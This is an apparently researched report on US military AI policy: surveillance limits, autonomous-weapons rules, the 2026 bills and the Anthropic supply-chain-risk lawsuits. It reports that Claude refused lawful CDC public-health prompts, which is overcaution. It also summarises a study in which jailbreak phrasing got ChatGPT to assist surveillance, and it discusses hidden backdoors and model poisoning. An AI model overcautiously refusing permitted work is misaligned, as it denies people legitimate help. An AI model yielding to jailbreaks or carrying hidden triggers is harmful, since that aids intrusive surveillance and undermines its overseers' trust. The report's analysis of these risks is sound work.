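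The White House's June memorandum on AI and national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), doesn't settle the question either. It tells agencies not to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which adds no limits on surveillance that is already authorized and lawful. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights.

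### How often ChatGPT helped with surveillance

Even where the law allows a profile, a model might refuse to help build it. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026), a study from October, tested how often the free public version of ChatGPT refused, using 110 requests in seven categories, including targeting individuals, inferring private traits and writing surveillance software. Half the requests were in plain language and half used jailbreak techniques from earlier research. Hussain ran the final set in May, each request in a fresh session without logging in, and had people rather than software judge every answer.

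ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 jailbreak-style ones (73%). The two sets of requests were for different things, so the gap doesn't measure how much the jailbreaks helped. A better indication is that 8 of the 22 failed plain requests succeeded when Hussain repeated them with a standard jailbreak phrase in front. Of the 40 jailbreak-style requests that worked, 35 produced answers with no mention of law or ethics and no suggestion of a less intrusive alternative.

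Hussain warns that such rates describe only the requests chosen, since nobody can draw a representative sample of everything a person might ask. Some of the requests could have come from people with ordinary technical jobs. OpenAI also does not disclose which model version its public site runs, so another researcher could not repeat the test exactly.

The study has limited relevance to the Pentagon. It measured advice and code, and did not test whether ChatGPT could profile a real person from real records. The military's version also runs behind filters that OpenAI says it controls, which may be stricter or looser than the public ones. But the results are a reason not to rely on a commercial model's training to stop surveillance that the law permits. If the public version helps an anonymous stranger with most plain requests, an analyst with an official purpose has little reason to expect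 a refusal.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is an internal policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected.

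The central requirement is that both kinds must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The military must test the weapons in realistic conditions, against an opponent trying to defeat them. A weapon that can't stay within the time and area its commander intended must stop attacking or prompt an operator for further input. Operators must also have clear controls for switching functions on and off.

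A Defense Department directive requires most new autonomous weapons to be approved by three senior officials before formal development and again by three before the military fields them. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is one of the officials who must approve a weapon before development. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles.

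"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and the directive sets no minimum. For example, an officer might launch a drone with orders to destroy any enemy radar of a certain type that it finds within a ten-mile square over the next two hours. The officer has decided what kind of target to attack, where and when, but the drone selects the specific radar and attacks it without anyone approving the strike. If the drone had passed its tests and reviews, the Pentagon could reasonably find that this satisfied the directive, even though the drone would be a fully autonomous weapon by Dario Amodei's definition.

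Pentagon policy does not require a person in the decision to fire, though even officers have misunderstood this. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quotes an Army colonel who said in 2021 that the policy did require it. "He is simply wrong," the paper says. The 2023 revision did not add the requirement. Experts told Breaking Defense that the revision clarified the process without imposing major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical concerns.

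The directive is also less restrictive than some of the Pentagon's arguments against Anthropic suggest. Michael's example of a drone swarm attacking a base falls close to one of its exemptions. A supervised weapon doesn't need the senior reviews if it defends a staffed base from a sudden or overwhelming attack and fires at objects rather than people. Shooting down a missile in space might need those reviews, but the directive doesn't prohibit it.

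### Whether the directive has changed in 2026

President Trump's June 5 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and review it every year. The new version must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI.

No updated version appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules. The Pentagon could have changed them without announcing it. A 2023 law requires it to notify the defense committees of Congress within 30 days of a change, but not to tell the public.

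A contractor that accepted "any lawful use" in January because it was satisfied with the directive would have learned in June that the president wanted the directive rewritten.

### The case for leaving it to Congress

Some lawmakers think neither Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth nor Amodei should set these limits. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, said at a Senate hearing that Congress had given the Pentagon almost no guidance on AI. According to a report carried by Newswav, she blamed both parties in Congress, not the Pentagon.

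A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used, and no official or chief executive could change it alone. It would also remove much of the contract dispute, because a supplier could sign an "any lawful use" clause without agreeing to a use that Congress had prohibited.

The usual argument against legislation is speed. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", and a definition Congress writes in 2026 may fit the weapons of 2030 badly. Supporters of legislation accept part of this. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), a one-page summary of the senator's bill, opens with the risk of falling behind China and Russia, then discusses human oversight. Congress also passes a defense authorization act nearly every year, so it has regular chances to correct mistakes.

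### The bills of 2026

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) lists three uses of AI that the Pentagon would have to give up. Two are domestic mass surveillance and launching or detonating nuclear weapons. The third, as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, is killing with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment". Slotkin's office promised in a statement that humans will authorize when and how such weapons fire. The bill's wording is weaker, because it uses the directive's flexible phrase.

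Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed firmer limits on June 2 in the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act. According to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon’s Use Of Artificial* (2026), the bill would prohibit mass domestic surveillance with AI, the use of AI to target or launch nuclear weapons, and the development of "offensive" fully autonomous weapons. The word "offensive" seems to leave room for the missile defenses that worried Michael. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reports that no other lawmaker had joined the bill, and that Gillibrand planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defense authorization act.

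Senators introduced two more bills on June 8. Adam Schiff's *S. 4697* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The other came from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the Senate's defense spending and Armed Services panels. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards around use* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) links that bill directly to the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist companies that insisted on safeguards.

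The Coons-Reed bill made the most progress, because the Republican majority on the Armed Services Committee accepted much of it into the Senate's draft defense authorization act. Slotkin told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, that inclusion in the base text, the version the committee starts from, meant the two parties agreed.

### What the Senate's draft would do

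Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, gives the fullest account of the committee's terms. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds some content to it. A weapon would have to:

- let an operator supervise it, intervene and end an attack
- have a fail-safe that returns it to manual control
- keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets

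The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, create a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

An operator who can end an attack has more control than the directive guarantees, but the draft does not require anyone to approve each target. The drone hunting for radars could still qualify if its operator had a working link and a stop button. Liang says the committee largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal describes an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, as blocking the removal of humans from the "kill chain". The amendment codifies the directive, so it can't guarantee more human involvement than the directive does, but it would stop the Pentagon from weakening the existing rule by rewriting its own policy.

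The surveillance terms are harder to judge. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Read literally, that would protect the woman in Dayton. Liang, however, finds the draft's protections less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. The effect of such a ban depends largely on whether it has an exception for surveillance that is otherwise lawful. Another bill from June, described by MeriTalk, would stop the Pentagon from acquiring personal data "in violation of federal privacy protections." If buying location data doesn't violate those protections, that wording would not stop the purchases.

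Critics object that the proposals would stop the military from using AI. González, who defends them in Responsible Statecraft, replies that it is misleading to say they would "prohibit" such use. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) make the opposite objection, arguing in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps remain in the protection of civilians. The draft also gives the Pentagon's operational test office a large role in testing, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

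These bills also mainly govern the Pentagon. Unless Congress passes a wider law, the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security could buy the same data and use a model to build the same profile.

### Where the legislation stood in December

The two Armed Services committees approved their versions of the defense authorization act in June, the House's by 44 to 12 and the Senate's by 18 to 9, according to MeriTalk. The House version gave the Pentagon much more discretion than the Senate's, requiring it to update the directive and consider many of the same issues but letting it decide most of them.

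The full House had passed its 2027 defense authorization bill by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to put robust limits in the final act.

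A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on December 8. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. The section headings in its first two titles, on procurement and research, mention autonomous ships and defenses against small drones, but no general rule on human judgment or AI surveillance. Such a rule could appear in a later title, so these headings don't show whether the Senate's framework survived. The text had no bill number yet that evening, and both chambers still had to pass it before it could go to President Trump.

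## Whether a supplier's usage limits make it a security risk

Two courts had to decide whether the Pentagon could treat a supplier as a supply chain risk if the supplier refused certain uses of its product but meant no harm. In August the California court ruled that the Pentagon could not do so under section 3252. In September the D.C. Circuit ruled, by two votes to one, that it could under section 4713. The judges disagreed mainly over whether a supplier has to be hostile to count as a risk, but also over how much warning the Pentagon owed Anthropic.

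### The Michael memorandum

Both designations relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. He completed it on March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it felt the Pentagon had crossed one of its "redlines". He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In his view, the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

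He then explained why he considered Anthropic hostile. In his account, the problem began as a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation". The risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and rose further when it asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He said the company then took the dispute to the press, and its leaders later questioned a use of Claude during active operations. All of these complaints are about Anthropic's conduct as a business partner, not a defect in Claude.

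Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the rest of the record to explain how Anthropic would disable Claude or what a backdoor might consist of. The Pentagon had also obtained a due diligence report, dated February 26, from an outside vendor, but Lin wrote that it contained no evidence of the risks that supposedly led to the designation.

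### What the government conceded about deployed models

Michael's most alarming claim, made in a sworn declaration on March 17, was that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that left this out and discussed only the risk from updates.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, had explained that the company has no access to a model once it hands the finished version to the Pentagon or its main contractor. The deployed model is static, so it cannot drift. Anthropic also can't patch it like ordinary software and has to train a complete replacement. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement with prompts that imitate real work before approving it. The government offered no evidence against any of this, and its lawyers told Lin that real-time access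 "is not DoW's true concern."

Their remaining concern was "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly corrupt a new version before delivering it. This concern has some basis, because testers can't rule out a hidden response to a prompt they haven't tried.

But the same is true of every other company's language model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests were inadequate, and it did not say that the Pentagon's audit of the Anthropic technology already in use had found anything malicious. Anthropic differed from other suppliers only in that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted the company.

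### Why Lin saw no adversary

Section 3252 covers the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Michael had argued that Anthropic met this definition because its "unreasonably restrictive terms" amounted to an operational veto. Lin held that Congress was concerned with "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms." She cited a 2010 Senate report about suppliers introducing counterfeit or malicious code. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

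The government's lawyers argued that a company that publicly criticized the Pentagon and questioned its use of Claude might turn to sabotage if it could not get its way. Lin thought they had not explained why a contract dispute would lead to sabotage. The private negotiations had been cordial for months, and the executive who raised a question about an operation had done nothing further. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary whenever it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". She said that even the greatest deference to the Pentagon's predictions could not make up for the missing explanation.

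Anthropic's openness is the best support for her reading. Sabotage depends on the customer not noticing, but Anthropic told the Pentagon exactly which uses it would not permit and offered to help it switch vendors.

Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government in Washington, agreed with Lin that national security cannot be "a phrase that ends judicial review", but said she gave too little weight to the operational risk of depending on a vendor that limits how its product is used. That risk is hard to describe as subversion by an adversary, which section 3252 requires. His argument fits the broader wording of section 4713 much better.

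### The steps Hegseth skipped

Lin also ruled that Hegseth had not followed the required procedure. Hegseth stated, as section 3252 requires, that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but neither the record nor the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees discuss any alternatives.

Michael, rather than the under secretary for intelligence, wrote the risk assessment, so the same official was both assessing the supplier and negotiating with it. He said reorganizations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for assessing AI suppliers, but he did not say that the Pentagon had amended the regulation or that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable.

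The government argued that any such mistakes were harmless, meaning they had not affected the outcome. Lin answered with the D.C. Circuit's own precedent, under which a complete failure to follow a required procedure is not harmless "if there is any uncertainty at all" about its effect. She thought Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had learned more, for instance that Anthropic had no way to switch Claude off.

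### A chance to answer first

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking away a person's liberty or property without due process. Damage to a company's reputation is not usually enough to trigger this protection, but it can be if the company also loses a legal right, a rule lawyers call "stigma-plus". Lin held that the government had officially labeled Anthropic an adversary and also taken away its right to compete for federal work.

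She relied heavily on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, on a public list of Chinese military companies. The court held that before listing the company, the Pentagon had to notify it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing, unless there was a specific need for urgency. Years before, the court had imposed the same duty on the State Department when it designated foreign terrorist organizations.

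The Pentagon offered Anthropic 30 days to appeal its section 3252 designation, but only after the designation took effect. Lin found no emergency that justified acting first. The Pentagon controls when it deploys each new Claude model, so it would have had time to exchange letters with Anthropic even if it really feared a corrupted future version. A reply would have been useful because Michael's assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have corrected.

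She limited her holding, accepting that the Pentagon can often use section 3252 without warning, either because the threat is urgent or because the target is a foreign actor without due process rights.

### The ban on contractors' unrelated business

The government had conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all business with Anthropic, so its lawyers argued that his post announcing the ban did not count as a real order. Courts can usually review only an agency's final decisions.

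Lin considered the post's practical effect. It came from the secretary himself, took effect immediately and left contractors no choice. Several law firms had warned clients that it might be safest to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic. She reasoned that an agency could escape review by exceeding its powers if courts refused to review orders that officials lacked the authority to issue. She held this part of the order unlawful.

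Lin also found that nine of the agencies that had cut off Claude on President Trump's instructions, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the State Department, had violated a law that forbids agencies to impose sanctions without legal authority. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin said the company had cited the relevant procurement statutes only in passing and had not proved the point.

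### The April refusal to suspend the designation

In Washington, Anthropic first asked for a stay to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of April 8 denied the stay. Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and, without trying to answer them, compared the harm each side would suffer in the meantime.

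They saw the harm to Anthropic as mainly financial. The loss might be significant, they wrote, and Anthropic would have no way to recover the money later. But Dario Amodei had said publicly that most customers were unaffected, and some evidence suggested the dispute had even helped the business. He had told employees that the public saw them "as the heroes" and that Claude was second in the app store.

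The judges did not want to make the military keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" in the middle of a war. They noted that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, which came with built-in safeguards. They also noted how badly relations had deteriorated. Amodei had called some of the Pentagon's statements "straight up lies". In their view, "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" weighed less than judicial interference with the military's choice of AI suppliers.

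This probably overstates what a stay would have done. Two weeks earlier, Lin had suspended the section 3252 designation without requiring the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. If the judges in Washington had also granted a stay, the Pentagon could still have ended its own contracts in the usual way. The judges' argument was stronger for Claude's use in other companies' military projects, because the government maintained that its ordinary powers did not cover those.

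The judges agreed to hear the case quickly. They asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, and the answer about changes before delivery became central to the government's case.

### Manipulation without a bad motive

The panel was visibly divided at oral argument on May 19. Katsas and Rao, both appointed by Trump, asked whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth, Bloomberg reported. Henderson, appointed by President George H. W. Bush, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (Whitford, 2026).

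Katsas wrote the majority opinion of September 25. Section 4713 covers sabotage, but also anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" technology to deny its use, and the dispute was over how far that phrase reaches. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile states and other bad actors. The majority rejected this, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. The majority read "manipulate" to mean only to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" something and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

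The text supports arguments on both sides. Congress wrote "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate", which suggests that it chose not to require malice for manipulation. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and lawyers often read a general word at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those listed before it.

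A practical argument also supports the majority. If a model refuses to work during an attack, the soldiers relying on it are in the same danger whether its maker is a foreign agent or a conscientious American company.

The majority's reading makes the definition too broad. Suppose a company sells the Army mapping software, and its brochure states that the software will not plot drone routes over American cities. Because the company skillfully arranges how the software works and declines to allow one use, the Army could call this a supply chain risk under that reading. The Army would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but a court that defers heavily to the military will seldom overturn those findings.

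### The evidence about Claude's design

The majority held that the Pentagon had ample support for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk. It relied on Claude's constitution, the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, and the earlier disagreement over a military use. The majority wrote that such questions called for "more deference" to the Pentagon because they involved "assessments of national security".

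On this reading, the government's concession about deployed models barely weakens its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic complains in its rehearing petition that the Pentagon changed its argument and now says its "true concern" is that the company can "make modifications before the deployment of each new version." Anthropic does make such modifications, as any developer does to produce a new version. If motive doesn't matter, the Pentagon only has to show that the company might train the next Claude to refuse something the military wants, not that anyone at Anthropic would poison a model.

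The fear that a new version of Claude might refuse military work is more realistic than the fear of sabotage, but the evidence for it is mixed. The two usage restrictions exist only in the contract, and it is unclear how much of Claude's constitution applies to the military versions. If a new version did refuse, the Pentagon could discover this in testing and keep using the old one.

### The CDC refusals

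The government's lawyers repeatedly cited only one actual failure, which was that the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. A public health agency has legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but a model trained to be cautious with the public may refuse such questions.

Lin found no evidence in the record that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with how the company fixed the problem. The incident therefore doesn't support fears of sabotage. The refusals were also obvious to users, whereas a poisoned model is dangerous because nobody notices the tampering.

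The incident does support the milder fear that Claude may be unreliable. Anthropic's safeguards hindered lawful government work without anyone intending it, which is the kind of case the D.C. Circuit's "what, not why" test would cover. Unlike the CDC, a commander under fire could not wait for a solution.

The CDC's experience is still weak evidence about the Pentagon's own risk. The military used a different model, made for national security work, and tested it on the planned tasks. What happened at the CDC is a reason to choose the right version of Claude and test it for unwanted refusals, but it would be a reason to exclude Anthropic altogether only if the company had been unable or unwilling to fix the problem.

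### Urgency and notice in Washington

Hegseth skipped the 30 days that section 4713 normally gives a supplier to respond. He cited an urgent national security interest "in a single conclusory sentence", according to Anthropic's petition. The company says the majority treated the missing notice as harmless error. If so, the ruling may leave largely open how serious an emergency must be before an agency can act without first giving notice. That was one of the questions the judges had called novel in April.

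Anthropic was able to respond after the designation. The D.C. Circuit's docket shows that the Pentagon had decided by June 4 whether to reconsider it. The designation remained in force, and the court later combined Anthropic's second petition with its first. An earlier reply arguably would have made no difference, since the Pentagon did not change its position after hearing the company's objections.

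But what an official does after announcing a decision as final is poor evidence of what he would have done if he had listened first. To change his mind, Hegseth would have had to reverse himself in public, in the middle of two lawsuits. Lin had considered the same excuse under section 3252 and refused to assume that a timely warning would have been useless.

The courts also split on the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest its exclusion. Anthropic replies that this contradicts the court's own precedents, and that an American company with a record of government service now "receives less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations." Because of *Hesai*, this is the company's strongest procedural argument. The majority's best answer is probably that Congress provided for urgent cases in section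 4713 and required a hearing soon afterward. But that answer requires the case to have been urgent, which the six-month phase-out makes doubtful.

### Henderson's dissent

Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She concluded that Congress had passed it to deal with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." Anthropic had not deceived anyone about its two restrictions. According to CCIA, she addressed only the statutory question. She did not need to address the company's constitutional claims, because the designation was unlawful if section 4713 did not cover Anthropic's conduct.

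According to the Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case, Henderson thought Anthropic fell within the definition of a supply chain risk. This appears to be an error in the summary, probably a missing "not", because she takes the opposite position in the passages CCIA quotes from her opinion.

She also said the majority's reasoning implies that, under Hegseth's "sterilized definition", a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is willing and able to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon considers unreasonably restrictive. Software companies routinely limit how customers may use their products. If she is right, a license condition can become grounds for a security finding as soon as the Pentagon objects to it.

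The words "able to enforce" may matter in later cases. A supplier that runs its own filters, as OpenAI says it does for the Pentagon, has more power to deny a use than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. The majority's test could apply more strongly to a company that accepted "any lawful use" but kept control of its filters than to one that wrote two restrictions into its contract but could not enforce them. The Pentagon has shown no sign of using the test that way.

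### How far both rulings can stand

The table compares the two courts on the points that both addressed.

| Question | California court, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the supplier have to be hostile? | Yes, an adversary acting covertly | No, its motive does not matter |
| Is Anthropic's role in making new versions of Claude enough? | No, any vendor could corrupt an update, and the Pentagon tests each one | Yes, together with the restrictions it builds in |
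| Did the skipped steps matter? | Yes | No, any error was harmless, by Anthropic's account of the ruling |
| Did Anthropic have a right to reply before it was excluded? | Yes | No, the chance to respond afterward was enough |

The rulings on the two definitions are compatible because Congress used "an adversary" in one statute and "any person" in the other, so a company can fall outside the first definition but within the second. The Pentagon can also comply with Lin's judgment and still exclude Claude under section 4713. Her judgment covers the February orders and the section 3252 designation, and she expressly left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully.

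The rest of the rulings is harder to reconcile. Lin found no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its models, while the D.C. Circuit found ample support for the Pentagon's fears. Those findings are compatible only because the D.C. Circuit did not address sabotage. The courts reached opposite results on due process, although both applied the same constitutional clause to the same company and the same week of events in March. They also disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech.

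Neither court has to follow the other. Lin's court is in the Ninth Circuit, so only the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court can overrule her. For now the D.C. Circuit's reading has more practical effect, because every challenge to a section 4713 order has to go there.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. Besides its arguments about notice and due process, the company contends that the majority's reading gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility or bad motive. It also challenges the majority's finding of no evidence of retaliation. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes the company's warning that American firms risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Later in the month, former CIA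 director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

To end Claude's exclusion, Anthropic probably has to win on the meaning of the statute or on its speech claim. In *Hesai* and the earlier terrorism cases, the D.C. Circuit found only procedural errors, so it left the designations in place and sent them back to the agencies. If the full court agreed with Anthropic only about notice, it might do the same here, and Claude would stay excluded while the Pentagon held a proper hearing.

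Legislative history, the record of what lawmakers said while writing a law, could help Anthropic's argument about the statute. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe different threats. The timing supports this criticism, because Congress passed the law in 2018, when it was worried about Kaspersky and Huawei and nobody was discussing American companies with strict terms of service.

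Frazier acknowledges that the legislative history can't settle the case alone. Many judges give little weight to what lawmakers said if the text is clear, though he notes that justices across the Supreme Court have recently looked beyond the text. Anthropic also has to explain why Congress wrote "any person" and forbade agencies to exclude a supplier solely for having foreign owners. Congress evidently did not mean to cover only foreign companies. But American suppliers can be saboteurs too, and a law that covers them may still require bad faith.

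### Where the appeals stand

The rehearing request was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20. A majority of the court's active judges would have to vote to grant it. Even if they did, the designation would remain in force unless the court suspended it, which the panel refused to do in April. If the court denies the request, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

In the Northern District of California, Lin's final judgment has probably made the government's paused appeal of her preliminary injunction moot, so the government would need a new appeal to challenge her reasoning. The Clearinghouse lists the case as closed on August 27. Neither CCIA nor Bot Mutiny mentions an appeal from the final judgment, but their accounts date from the first half of October, before the usual 60-day deadline to appeal.

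## How courts tell a security reason from a political one

The two courts in Anthropic's cases also disagreed about whether the government had punished the company for its speech. Judges cannot directly learn why an official acted, and an official may both distrust a supplier and resent its criticism. US courts have several tests for such cases, and the choice of test can decide the outcome, because some let a judge look for the real motive while others require her to accept almost any plausible security reason.

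### Retaliation

In First Amendment law, retaliation means that the government penalizes someone because of protected speech. A court works through four steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the First Amendment protects what it said.
2. It shows that the government then did something that would discourage an ordinary person from speaking.
3. It shows that the speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the government's decision.
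4. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing if the plaintiff had kept quiet.

*Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (Calvert, 2026) lists the first three as what Anthropic has to prove. The fourth comes from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). Fred Doyle, an untenured Ohio teacher, called a radio station and told it about his principal's memo on how teachers should dress. The school board then decided not to rehire him, citing both the call and obscene gestures he had made at students. A lower court ordered the board to rehire him because the call had played a substantial part in its decision.

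The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that if the board would have dropped Doyle for the gestures alone, his call to a radio station should not protect his job. The Court sent the case back to determine what the board would have done without the call, and the board eventually won.

The first step is easy for a newspaper interview about a public issue. It is harder for a refusal to sign a contract, which is a business decision as well as a statement. In a brief with four other organizations, the free speech group FIRE (2026) argues that a developer's choices about what its model will say are protected expression. At the second step, harsh words from an official are usually not enough. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that a college board had not violated the First Amendment by formally reprimanding one of its own members. But an insult can be evidence of why an official later imposed a real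 penalty.

The fourth step applies to each penalty separately. Suppose the owner of a company that guards an air base tells a reporter that the base is badly run. A week later the Air Force cancels the contract and bars the company from all federal work for three years. Inspectors had twice found the company's guards asleep the month before. The Air Force could probably prove that it would have canceled the contract anyway. It would have more trouble justifying the three-year ban, unless it normally bans companies whose guards fall asleep.

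### Speech by government contractors

In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court extended the First Amendment's protection against retaliation for speech to government contractors. Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a county in Kansas and often criticized its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Court held that he could sue. It told the lower courts to use the balancing test that already applied to public employees, which weighs the value of the speech against the government's interest in getting its work done.

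The balancing test gives the government a second defense. Even if the commissioners admitted that they dropped Umbehr because of what he said, they could argue that his attacks had made it impossible to work with him. For the other defense, that they would have dropped him anyway, they had to rely on what they knew and believed at the time. A fault they discovered later would not support that defense, though it might reduce his damages.

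In *Umbehr*, the Court ruled only on existing business relationships, so it did not decide whether a company bidding for its first government contract has the same protection. The balancing test makes most sense when the government is acting as a customer. If the commissioners had also tried to cut Umbehr off from his private customers, they could not have justified it by the county's need for trash collection.

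### Pressure through other companies

Officials can also hurt a speaker by pressuring the businesses it depends on. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, offered to go easy on insurers' violations if they stopped serving gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, as quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, wrote that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly."

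Officials may still criticize a company and urge others to avoid it. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) places the line between trying to "convince" and trying to "coerce". To tell which an official was doing, courts consider her tone, her power over the businesses she addressed, whether they took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences.

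The NRA won without having to prove its allegations. The Court was reviewing a dismissal, so it assumed they were true, as The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) explains. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for Vullo, holding that the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to make her personally liable for damages. That protection does not apply when a company asks a court only to stop the pressure.

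### When the stated reason is false

A pretext is an official reason that is not the real one. The leading case is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), about the first Trump administration's plan to ask every household about citizenship in the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But the record showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another agency to request it. The Justice Department sent its request only after Ross had spoken to the attorney general.

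The Court found, by five votes to four, that the voting rights explanation seemed "contrived" and sent the decision back. The administration then dropped the question. The majority had also held that the evidence could reasonably support adding the question. A decision that an official could have defended honestly may therefore fail because he gave a false reason for it.

In that ruling, however, the Court accepted that officials often have political reasons they don't mention, and that this alone does not make a decision unlawful. Judges normally consider only the agency's own record unless there is a strong showing of bad faith. Proving that a stated reason is false doesn't reveal the true one, which might be an intention to punish a critic, but might also be a budget problem or a diplomatic promise.

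### Deference on national security

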